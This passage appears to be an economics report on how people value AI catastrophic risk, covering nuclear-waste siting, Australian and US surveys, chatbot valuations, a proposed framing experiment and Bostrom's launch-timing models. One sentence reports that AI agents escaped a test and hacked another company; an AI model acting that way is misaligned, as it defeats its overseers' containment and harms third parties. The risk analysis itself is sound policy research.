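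*Incentives and Siting Process for RW facilities* reports a survey in which several kinds of incentives persuaded some Wisconsin residents to accept a nuclear waste facility. It concludes that packages of incentives may work better than single ones, and suggests that independent monitoring and access to credible information may matter as much as money.

Switzerland's later experience is consistent with that. Voters in the canton that includes Wolfenschiessen rejected the project there in 1995 and 2002. In 2022, Nagra proposed a different site, Nördlich Lägern. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports majority support for it in a national survey. According to Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*, almost three quarters of respondents believed geology, and thus safety, had determined the choice.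 Nagra commissioned the survey, and most respondents live far from the site. Still, people in the region were less likely than the country as a whole to expect harm to health or the environment.

### What divides workers from residents

The wage and siting studies measure different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Kniesner and colleagues compare WTA with WTP. The siting studies test only whether a given payment is enough, and none measures what people would pay to remove an existing repository. But the results do conflict on whether money can make danger acceptable. Wage studies indicate that it can, at a fairly steady price, while in Nevada and Switzerland offers of several thousand dollars a year failed to persuade people to accept a repository.

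A worker who regrets taking a dangerous job can quit, and a resident near a hazardous facility can move away, though she may have to sell her house, perhaps for less than she paid. Neither could escape a risk of human extinction by leaving.

Workers who take dangerous jobs accept the risk voluntarily and only for themselves, but a town that votes 51 to 49 to host a waste repository imposes the risk on the nearly half of voters who opposed it. A national vote on AI would also impose risk on its opponents, as well as on people in other countries, who would have no say.

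These two differences can't be the whole explanation, because the New Zealand survey let people choose where to live and many still demanded far more to accept danger than they would pay to avoid it. Either real choices and experience narrow this gap, or the wage data leave out most of the people who show it.

Trust in the operator also matters more to residents than to workers. A worker can often see that a machine has no guard, but residents have to rely on the operator's word about waste that will stay dangerous long after they die. The public cannot inspect an advanced AI system either. If the siting results carry over, independent monitoring of AI developers would increase acceptance more than a cash dividend would, at least while people distrust the developers. A survey could test this by varying the payment and the monitoring separately across respondents.

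Crowding-out is another reason to expect people to accept more AI risk for a cure than for money, even when they value the two equally. A yearly check from an AI company looks like a payment for consent, so it could weaken support as the Swiss offer did. A new cancer treatment is one of the technology's purposes, and people may not see it as a bribe.

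## Surveys about AI: giving up benefits and accepting danger

Australian researchers asked people whether they would accept a risk of catastrophe from AI in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Half would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe. Most people surveyed were also willing to wait decades for advanced AI if the wait made it safer. These results don't show whether there is a gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay for AI, because the two questions involved different benefits and different changes in risk. An experiment to test for the gap would be inexpensive, but apparently nobody has run one.

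### The Australian survey

Researchers at the University of Queensland questioned 933 Australians for the 2025 round of the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports two results that involve a trade-off.

| | Delay question | Climate question |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Falls from 5% to 0.5% | 1% |
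| Benefit at stake | Advanced AI comes 10 years later | A solution to climate change and 20 more years of life |
| Result | 80% would support the delay | Half would not accept the risk |

A majority also supported delays as long as 50 years.

The delay question concerns WTP. In its scenario, advanced AI is coming with a 5% risk, and people say whether they would give up ten years of its benefits to make it safer. The climate question concerns WTA, because people say whether a benefit is large enough for them to accept a danger.

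Neither question asked for the most a person would give up or the least they would accept, so the answers only set limits on WTP and WTA. Four in five respondents would wait at least ten years, and the median respondent would apparently wait 50 years or more. For half the respondents, the WTA for a 1% risk is higher than the value of the climate solution and the extra years.

Noetel does not say how the survey defined a catastrophe, though he mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes as possible causes. Respondents may have had very different dangers in mind, from an attack that kills thousands to human extinction. They also answered before OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025.

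### Why the two answers give no ratio

A ratio of WTA to WTP compares two amounts for the same change, but the delay question involves a 4.5-percentage-point reduction in risk and the climate question involves a one-point increase. The amounts are also in different units. The delay question uses years of waiting, while the climate question uses a stable climate and longer lives. These can't be converted because nobody has measured how many years of waiting for AI are worth 20 years of life.

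A person can give up a lot to reduce a risk and also refuse a lot to accept a smaller one without reference dependence, meaning that neither answer depends on their starting point. Suppose that ten years without advanced AI would cost everyone 9 units of welfare, that the climate solution and longer life are worth 5 units, and that people differ only in how much they value each percentage point of safety. Anyone who values a point at more than 2 units supports the delay, because 4.5 points are then worth more than 9 units. Anyone who values a point at more than 5 units also refuses the climate offer. If 20% of people value a point at less than 2 units, 30% at between 2 and 5, and 50% at more than 5, their answers match SARA's survey results exactly.

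Standard theory easily explains the support for delay. Take the person from the worked example, whose yearly welfare is 7 − 1/c, and suppose she has 40 years left to live. Even if AI made her consumption infinite as soon as it arrived, she would support the ten-year delay:

- Without the delay, she has a 95% chance of 40 years at a welfare of 7, which is worth 266.
- With the delay, she has 10 years at today's welfare of 6 and then a 99.5% chance of 30 years at 7, which is worth about 269.

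With a 50-year delay she would never see advanced AI, and she would support that delay too unless AI raised her consumption by more than 46%. So a poll in which 80% of people back a delay is not evidence of loss aversion.

The refusals are much harder to explain. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of dying at once takes away less than five months of life on average, and the offer would add 20 years. The person in the worked example would accept a risk as high as one in three for the extra years alone. If she discounted future years at 3% a year, she would still accept 16%. Giving lost years twice the weight of added ones would lower her limit only from one in three to one in five. She would refuse a 1% risk only if she gave lost years about 50 times the weight of added ones.

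Half of Australians probably don't weigh losses that heavily, so many of the refusals must have other causes. Some people may not have believed in the benefits, or may have expected medicine and clean energy to deliver them eventually without advanced AI. Others may think the end of humanity is far worse than the sum of everyone's deaths, as Jones suggests many people do, or may object to trading lives for anything. All of these people would also have good reason to support a delay.

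The survey also shows why the safety standard people expect is a poor guide to the maximum risk they would accept. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high. If the half who did not turn down the climate offer would accept it, at least 44% of the sample expects aviation-level safety and would also take the 1% risk. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one covers a single flight and the other a single catastrophe. But people can sincerely expect a very strict standard when nobody mentions a benefit, and accept a much looser one when the benefit is large enough.

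Support for delay also doesn't always show a willingness to give up benefits, because a person who thinks AI does more harm than good gives up nothing when it comes later. This view is common, at least in the United States. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% thought its impact was positive, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

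Many Australians want AI to slow down even without being promised a lower risk. VOV's *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a Resolve Political Monitor poll in which 31% of Australians said AI development should be slower and another 10% supported a pause. If all of this 41% would also have supported SARA's ten-year delay, only about half of the delay's supporters needed the cut in risk to persuade them. This estimate is rough because the surveys differ in their samples and wording. SARA's researchers could measure the share directly by asking a separate group about a ten-year delay that leaves the risk at 5%.

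### What people demand to give up AI tools

Economists have better data on what today's AI is worth to its users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would accept a sum of money to give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each amount.

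Average willingness to accept (WTA) for giving up all chatbots for a month was $98 in July 2025 (1,491 participants) and $124.50 in March 2026 (1,908 participants). The median was far lower, rising from about $3 to about $11, so half of participants in March 2026 would have given up chatbots for a month for about $11 or less. Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation.

As in the road-safety surveys, the average depends on how analysts treat people who turn down every offer. About 12% of users refused even $500, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped all valuations at that amount, which they describe as conservative. On the curve that matches their median and average for 2026, a $1,000 cap would raise the average to about $200, and removing the cap would make the average infinite because the upper tail is so long. The median would stay at about $11.

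Collis and Brynjolfsson first estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* that these valuations total $97 billion a year for the United States. They multiplied a monthly value of $98 per user by 12 months and 82 million users, according to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their comparison with the roughly $7 billion that four leading companies earned from generative AI in the country in 2024. With newer user counts, the estimate rose to $116 billion for July 2025 and $172 billion for March 2026. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion for July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

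None of the participants considered a risk of catastrophe, but the value of a statistical life (VSL) allows a rough comparison between that risk and the benefits of chatbots. At a VSL of $10 million, the average user's $124.50 a month is worth as much as a reduction of about 1 in 6,700 in her risk of dying that year. For the median user, the reduction is only about 1 in 73,000. Ten years without chatbots would be a loss worth about $15,000 to the average user, while a cut of 4.5 percentage points in her risk of death would be worth $450,000, or 30 times as much.

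That comparison helps explain why a delay is popular among people who think of AI as a chatbot. It is weak evidence about whether they would be right to support one, because the systems a delay would postpone could be worth far more than today's. The valuations may also leave out some collective losses. Each participant considered a month without AI while everyone else kept it. Her loss might be larger than under a general delay, because her colleagues would have an advantage over her, or smaller, because she would still benefit from medicines and software that other people made with AI.

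Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured only willingness to accept, reasoning that users already have the tools. Judging by research on other digital goods, the same people might pay a very different amount for chatbots if they had to buy access.

| Good, price per month | Median WTP | Median WTA | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of personal data | $5 | $80 | 16 |
| Use of Facebook | $1 | $59 | 59 |
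| AI chatbots, March 2026 | Not measured | About $11 | Unknown |

The privacy figures come from *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019), a survey of 2,416 Americans. The Facebook figures come from a pilot experiment in *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?* (Sunstein, 2018). *Valuing Facebook* (2019), a later national survey, found a very large gap for other social media platforms too. Sunstein calls gaps this large a "superendowment effect" because they are many times the usual ratio of about 2.

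Unrealistically low offers to pay probably explain much of the Facebook gap. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) gives the wording of such an experiment, in which one group of users named the most they would pay each month to use Facebook and a separate group named the least they would accept to stop. People are used to getting Facebook free, and Sunstein suggests that many of those who offered almost nothing were protesting against the idea of a charge. In the safety surveys, by contrast, shoppers and drivers mostly protested by refusing any payment to accept danger.

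Both kinds of protest could occur with AI. Someone who thinks developers should make their products safe at their own expense might refuse to give up any benefits for safety, however much she fears a catastrophe. Her zero would lower the average WTP and widen the gap between WTP and WTA, even though she values safety.

Privacy is a closer parallel to safety than Facebook is, because people either pay to keep a protection or sell it. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) also found, in a field experiment, that people valued their data very differently depending on whether they would receive money to disclose private information or pay to protect information that would otherwise be public. The order in which they considered the options mattered too, as query theory would predict. A leak of personal data is a far smaller harm than a catastrophe, so the ratio of 16 is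 not an estimate of the ratio for AI risk.

If a person's reference state already includes AI, the right measures are WTA for giving up the tools and WTP for reducing the risk. If the reference state is a safer world without advanced AI, they are WTP for gaining the tools and WTA for accepting the added risk. An analyst who values chatbots by WTA and safety by WTP therefore adopts the starting point most favorable to AI on both sides of the comparison. That may be reasonable for tools that people use every day, but the argument that users "already possess" them doesn't extend to systems that no one has built.

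### How wording changes support for a slowdown

Ordinary opinion polls are even further from measuring a price, because pollsters seldom tell respondents how much safer a slowdown would make them or what they would give up for it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of the 1,277 respondents said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead.

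55% of respondents favored a slowdown, and 73% chose safety over staying ahead of foreign competition. Most of this difference comes from people who were undecided about one question but not the other. Almost a third of respondents gave no opinion about a slowdown, while only about 4% failed to choose between safety and competition. Among people who took a side, 81% favored the slowdown and 76% chose safety, so the figures don't show that mentioning foreign competition made people more cautious.

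Whether a survey offers a middle option matters just as much. Minderoo, an Australian foundation, found that most Australians want a balance between innovation and protection from harm. When they could choose only minimal or strict rules, they decisively favoured strict ones, even at the expense of innovation. One SARA question also had no middle option, and 74% said they were more worried that government would regulate AI too little than too much. Such questions make people in the middle pick a side, so their answers show which way they lean but not how far.

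Some polls do mention a trade-off. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey which found that two-thirds of the British public think AI companies should face close regulation even if that slows development. This shows that people would give up something, but respondents had to imagine for themselves whether the delay would last a few months or a generation, so their answer is compatible with almost any WTP.

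Researchers have also varied the consequences of AI that they describe to respondents. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes a survey in 11 countries in spring 2024. Demand for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. This change is consistent with standard theory because respondents were reacting to different outcomes. A test of reference dependence has to keep the outcomes the same and change only the starting point.

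### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to gain and loss versions of the same choice about AI risk. There is good evidence that such wording matters on other topics. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Half the participants see the options described by how many people are saved, and half by how many die.

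*Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the problem with a large American sample, using a scale from 1 (strongly favor the certain option) to 6 (strongly favor the gamble). The average answer was 2.85 when the wording mentioned lives saved and 3.84 when it mentioned deaths. People leaned toward the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, although the consequences were identical. If this carries over to AI, people may accept more danger when they hear how many patients will die without AI than when they hear how many it will save.

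*Twin-2K-500* isolates the effect of wording because both groups faced the same disease. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) does not isolate it for its human participants, who read about a disease outbreak and a reserve fund only in terms of gains, and about a storm and a wildfire only in terms of losses. If they gambled more in the loss scenarios, the reason could be the wording or the different subject matter. The researchers wrote a mirrored version of every scenario but gave those versions only to AI models. Comparing SARA's delay and climate questions has the same weakness, because the starting point is not the only difference between them.

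For AI, the cleanest design would describe worlds A and B to everyone in the same words and change only which of them is the current course. All participants would read this:

> Here are two ways AI could develop over the next 20 years.
>
> Path A: The average adult in your country has $50,000 a year to spend. There is a 2 in 100 chance that AI causes a disaster that kills most people on Earth.
>
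> Path B: The average adult in your country has $60,000 a year to spend. There is a 4 in 100 chance that AI causes a disaster that kills most people on Earth.

A random third of them would then read, "Your country is now on Path A. Voters will decide whether to stay on Path A or switch to Path B." Another third would read the same sentences with A and B exchanged. The rest would read, "Your country has not yet taken either path. Voters will decide between Path A and Path B." Everyone would finish with the same text:

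> Neither choice costs anything to carry out, and the country cannot change paths for 20 years. Which path would you vote for?

The risks are those of the invented worlds A and B, added up over 20 years. The question gives income and risk as totals because a phrase such as "$10,000 more" would make A the starting point. It rules out a later change so that people cannot vote for the current path merely to wait for better evidence. The researchers should randomize which path comes first and whether income or risk comes first, since the order of the reasons may affect the answer.

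Under standard theory, a person's choice between the two paths does not depend on which one is current, even with an income effect. Random assignment makes the three groups alike on average, so the same share of each should vote for B. If B gets more votes when it is the current path than when A is, people's preferences depend on their reference state.

The group with no current path corresponds to the choosers in the mug experiments. Suppose B gets 40% of the vote when A is labeled current and 60% when B is. If B gets 58% with no current path, the label mostly makes people reluctant to accept new danger. If B gets 42%, the label mostly makes them reluctant to give up income they already have. Policymakers would want to know which effect is larger, because only reluctance to accept danger would make it harder to persuade the public to accept more AI.

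### How many people the test needs

The usual targets are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. To detect a difference between 50% and 60% voting for B, the number of people in each group must be about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 people per group would be enough, or 1,170 for all three groups. Detecting a difference of only five points would take about 1,560 people per group. SARA's sample of 933, divided into two groups, would have been large enough to detect a difference of about nine points. Cost is therefore no obstacle to the test, which a polling company could add to an ordinary national survey.

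The researchers should test the numbers on a small sample first. If nearly everyone votes for A whatever its label, the label can't change the vote much. They could then raise the income in B or lower its risk until the vote is close to even.

### What could spoil the result

Some people may vote to stay on the path labeled as current because they assume experts judged it sensible. They would be responding to a belief about risk, as the Swiss villagers might have been, so the researchers should ask everyone after the vote how likely the disaster is on each path. If people give higher odds of disaster on B when A is the current path than when B is, different beliefs could explain some of the difference in votes. Telling participants that a coin toss decided the country's path would remove the hint of expert approval, but it would also make the scenario less realistic.

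Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. Participants already live in a world with AI, and one sentence in a questionnaire may not change their starting point. A woman who uses a chatbot every day may think of B as normal even after reading that her country is on A. The researchers could ask all participants which path feels more like the world they live in now, and check whether the label changed their answers. If it did not, the experiment failed to change people's reference state and cannot show whether their preferences depend on it.

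A test with real consequences cannot involve a catastrophe, but it could involve a smaller danger from AI, such as a loss of privacy. Researchers could borrow from List's swaps at the sports-card show and from the field experiment by Acquisti and colleagues. Half the participants would receive a month of a powerful AI assistant that keeps their data, and half would receive a weaker one that deletes it. Everyone could then swap for free. Because assignment is random, the same share of each half should end up with the powerful assistant, and any difference would again be reference dependence.

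### Recording amounts and refusals

The vote shows whether the starting point matters but not how large the gap is. To measure the gap, participants whose country is on Path A could state their WTA, the smallest amount of extra yearly spending that would make B's risk acceptable. Those whose country is on Path B could state their WTP, the most yearly spending they would give up to have A's risk.

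These amounts can differ under standard theory because people on Path B start out richer. The effect is small here, and it can make the amount people would pay larger than the amount they would demand. If $50,000 corresponds to a consumption of 1 and the disaster would come at once, the person in the worked example would demand about $7,100 to accept B's risk if she starts in A, and would pay about $7,900 to remove it if she starts in B. If typical answers were $15,000 and $6,000, as in the invented example of worlds A and B, the income effect could not explain the gap.

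Surveys should include an answer such as "No amount would be enough" for people who would refuse any sum, and researchers should not later replace it with a number. The survey could then ask people who chose this answer the same question with the added risk reduced to 1 in 10,000 and finally to 1 in a million. This would separate people who object to the size of the risk from people who object to the trade itself. A follow-up question about reasons should also let people say that they doubted the benefits or distrusted whoever was offering them.

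Anyone on Path B who would give up nothing should say whether they place no value on the extra safety or think someone else should give something up for it.

The vote doesn't need these precautions, because people who reject the trade on principle can simply choose A. But they will choose A whatever its label, so the more of them there are, the less the label can affect the result. SARA's climate question suggests that half the public might never vote for B. If so, a ten-point difference between the groups would mean that the label had changed the votes of a fifth of the other half.

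## The dispute over the starting point: is the world without advanced AI safe?

This report has so far described world A, which has less AI, as the safer of the two invented worlds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes this description because people in A still die of old age and disease. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field, might save them, so he sees the danger from AI as a risk people would take to escape another danger.

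### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison that Tam Hunt, Roman Yampolskiy and others have made between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A healthy roulette player can put down the gun, but Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live only several more months without bypass surgery. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. Similarly, about 170,000 people already die every day in a world without superintelligence.

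His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it:

- **Never launching:** Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years.
- **A successful launch:** He assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years on average.
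- **A failed launch:** Everyone dies at once, with probability x.

Launching therefore gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends on how much life AI adds. If it added only 20 years to a remaining 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The model also treats every year of life as equally valuable, so a person would be indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that would either double her remaining life or kill her immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept that bet.

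The paper's tables label these thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", which is easy to misread. In an online reply to a reader, he wrote that the simple model is not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, if the assumptions hold.

### From "now or never" to "now or later"

Bostrom's later models change the assumptions about how people value their years. With a 3% discount rate, which gives less weight to years further in the future, the 1,400 years count as 32.6 years and the 40 years count as 18.2, so the break-even risk falls to 44%. The break-even risk is higher if life after a successful launch is twice as good, and lower if extra years matter less to someone who already has many, which he models by raising the total value of those years to the power of 0.74.

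He also lets people wait while research makes AI safer. The table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions, each added to the row above | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
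| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

In the first row, launching immediately gives the average person 700 years of life, never launching gives her 40, and waiting 9.4 years gives her about 910. Launching immediately at 50% risk is far better than never launching, but it is still a mistake if people can wait.

In the model, 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. Waiting is still worthwhile at first, because a year of research lowers the risk by five percentage points. The yearly reduction shrinks as the risk falls, and once the risk is down to about 19%, the reduction no longer makes up for the deaths.

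The speed of safety research matters as much as the starting risk. If research cut the risk by only 1% a year, launching immediately would be best under the simple model even at a starting risk of 50%, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. If research cut it by 90% a year, a delay of less than two years would be enough. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

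The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. That is less than a third of the 2.5% that Bostrom assumes. With a rate of 1%, to allow for the ageing of people alive today, the best delay in the simple model would be about 17 years, and the risk left at launch would be 8%.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They think it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but that rushing would kill everyone and the real alternative is to take the time to do it properly. Bostrom's timing models already allow for this alternative, so the remaining disagreement is largely about which numbers to use in them. With a starting risk of 99% and the same yearly progress, his simple model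 favors a 16-year delay, but with no progress it favors never launching.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that sick people have better chances without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research, specialized AI tools and the preservation of their brains until doctors can revive them. If ordinary medicine doubled the average person's remaining life to 80 years, the now-or-never threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%, but the best delay would rise from 9 years to 15. Readers of Bostrom's paper complained that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is. He replied that such progress would justify a longer wait, but that longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation.

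In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research advances fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, developers should launch sooner when a system passes and later when it fails. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programs or become permanent. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

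### Whose survival counts

All these results use what philosophers call a person-affecting view, in which only people alive today count. On an impersonal view, future generations count too. Old age does not end humanity even though it kills every individual, so the main risk of delay is that some other disaster, such as a war or an engineered plague, destroys civilization first.

The harm from delay may be much smaller. Suppose other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The delay that maximizes humanity's chance of survival is then about 38 years, which brings the risk from AI below 1%. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, studied this kind of trade-off and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also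 found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. One reader objected that the simple model would then approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that horrifying, yet the original gamble, a 97% chance that everyone dies, is arguably worse because it could leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. This may be true, but it relies on moral considerations that the model leaves out.

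He does consider people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Readers objected that people also want humanity to survive. He answered that this belongs in a separate analysis, and that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct overall.

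Evidence on how much the public cares about future generations is mixed. Nevadans asked about nuclear waste cared a great deal about them, but one defender of Bostrom's approach cited a study in which participants, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

### Whether the patients have agreed

Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence that might kill everyone, whereas a heart patient can refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

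Existing polls do not show that the public has agreed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Their opposition is conditional, but the question does not specify how safe superintelligence would have to be.

Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. The Australian survey partly supports him, since half of respondents refused that risk for an offer that included 20 more years of life. By contrast, Bostrom's formula for the diminishing value of extra years, without discounting, implies that people should accept a 26% risk for the 20 years alone.

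In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. Häggström thinks this kind of defense is too convenient, because Bostrom can argue for speed and then, when challenged, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. The complaint has some basis. The paper disclaims any policy recommendation, but its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this depends on the person-affecting view.

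### What is true of world A and what feels normal

The comparison with surgery combines a factual claim about what happens to people in world A with a suggestion about which state they should treat as normal.

Bostrom is right that the world without advanced AI is not safe for the people in it, and a fair survey would mention ordinary deaths in both worlds. But the heart patient in his analogy has only months to live, while the average person has 40 years. A patient with 40 years left could reasonably wait for a better surgeon.

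These facts change the outcomes people are comparing, not their starting point. They make A worse than it first appeared, and B better if AI does extend life. Under standard theory, if a survey fully describes both worlds, people should give the same answer whether it calls the choice surgery or roulette.

People's own sense of their starting point is a separate matter, which none of the AI surveys measured. Many people may regard ageing as a normal part of life, even though they know it will kill them. They would then see a much longer life as a gain and a risk of dying in a catastrophe as a loss. Someone with terminal cancer is more likely to feel that she is already losing her life and that AI offers a chance to keep it.

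Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people value additional life. It could also mean they would be reluctant to risk the time they have.

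### The course already under way

People may instead measure gains and losses against the future they expect. Companies are already investing in more powerful systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A woman who expects AI to cure her illness within ten years may feel a pause in AI development as the loss of that cure, even though she has never had it.

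Someone who expects advanced AI to bring both benefits and danger would see a lower risk as an improvement and might give up some benefits to get it. The Australian question about delay described the choice this way, and most respondents supported the delay.

Whether this starting point is factually correct depends on whether anyone can still change course. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that a moratorium could be in countries' own interest if the cost of losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. If so, world B is only one possible future, and anyone who treats it as settled assumes what is still in dispute.

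The expected future can also change. Twenty years into a pause, people might come to see a world without superintelligence as normal, and a launch would again look like a new danger. This is one way a temporary pause could become permanent, as Bostrom fears.

### The same policy from each starting point

Suppose world B offers better medicine instead of more money. Each year it prevents 1.5 ordinary deaths per 1,000 people but adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone. Under standard theory, a woman who cares only about her own survival would choose B, because her total risk of death is lower there.

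Now suppose losses count twice as much as gains for her. If she starts in A and regards ageing as normal, the medicine counts as a gain of 1.5 and the catastrophe risk as a loss of 2, so she stays in A. If she regards a long, healthy life as normal, death from either cause is a loss. The ordinary deaths that B would prevent count as 3 and the added catastrophe risk as 2, so she chooses B. If she already expects B, a moratorium would take away protection that counts as 3 and add safety that counts as only 1, so she opposes it.

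| What she treats as her starting point | Question she faces | Her limit, per 1,000 people a year | What is on offer | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with ageing as normal | What benefit would you demand to accept the danger? (WTA) | At least 2 deaths prevented | 1.5 deaths prevented | A |
| A, as a fatal condition | How much danger would you accept as the price of a cure? (WTP, paid in safety) | At most 1.5 of added risk | 1 of added risk | B |
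| B, as the course under way | What benefit would you give up to remove the danger? (WTP) | At most 0.5 deaths prevented | Giving up 1.5 deaths prevented | B |

She will accept a risk of at most 0.75 in 1,000 for the same medicine if she regards ageing as normal, and at most 1.5 in 1,000 if she regards it as a fatal condition. A pollster could therefore double the figure by persuading her to see ageing as a fatal condition, without changing any fact about either world.

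The starting point matters less to someone who cares strongly about humanity's survival. If the woman thought a catastrophe was more than three times as bad as her own death, she would choose A in all three rows.

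## Which framing suits which policy question

A government that has to decide about a dangerous AI system cannot wait until its citizens agree on a starting point. It needs a rule for choosing between WTP and WTA, and there are four main candidates:

- By entitlement, analysts use WTA if the public has a right to be free of the risk, and WTP if it must buy its safety.
- By reference state, they use WTA for whatever people experience as a loss.
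- By caution, they always use WTP, because it is the lower figure and the easier one to measure.
- By symmetry, they use one value in both directions, because they regard the gap as an error.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. Each resident of the country would pay at most $3,000 to avoid the added risk and would demand at least $12,000 to accept it. The release is worth $8,000 per resident to the company.

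### Who has to pay whom

If the company has the right to release the model, residents have to pay it not to. They can offer $3,000 each, but the company wants $8,000 each, so the release goes ahead. If residents have the right to be free of the risk, the company has to pay for their consent. It can offer at most $8,000 each, but residents want $12,000, so the release does not happen.

According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely should reach the same outcome whoever starts with the right. The theorem fails here because residents value safety four times as much when they already have a right to it.

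Cost–benefit analysis cannot settle who should hold the right, because it favors whoever already holds it, just as it favored the status quo in the choice between worlds A and B. Transferring the right from the company to residents would be worth $3,000 to residents and cost the company $8,000. Transferring it the other way would be worth $8,000 to the company and cost residents $12,000. Who holds the right affects whether a release goes ahead only when the release is worth between $3,000 and $12,000 to the company. A release worth less than $3,000 fails and one worth more than $12,000 goes ahead, whoever holds the right.

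The case for the entitlement rule is easiest to see with a smaller danger. A man who wants to store explosives in his neighbour's cellar has to ask how much she would accept to allow it. It would be strange to measure her objection by how much she could afford to pay him to keep them out, and a poor neighbour's objection would then count for less than a rich one's.

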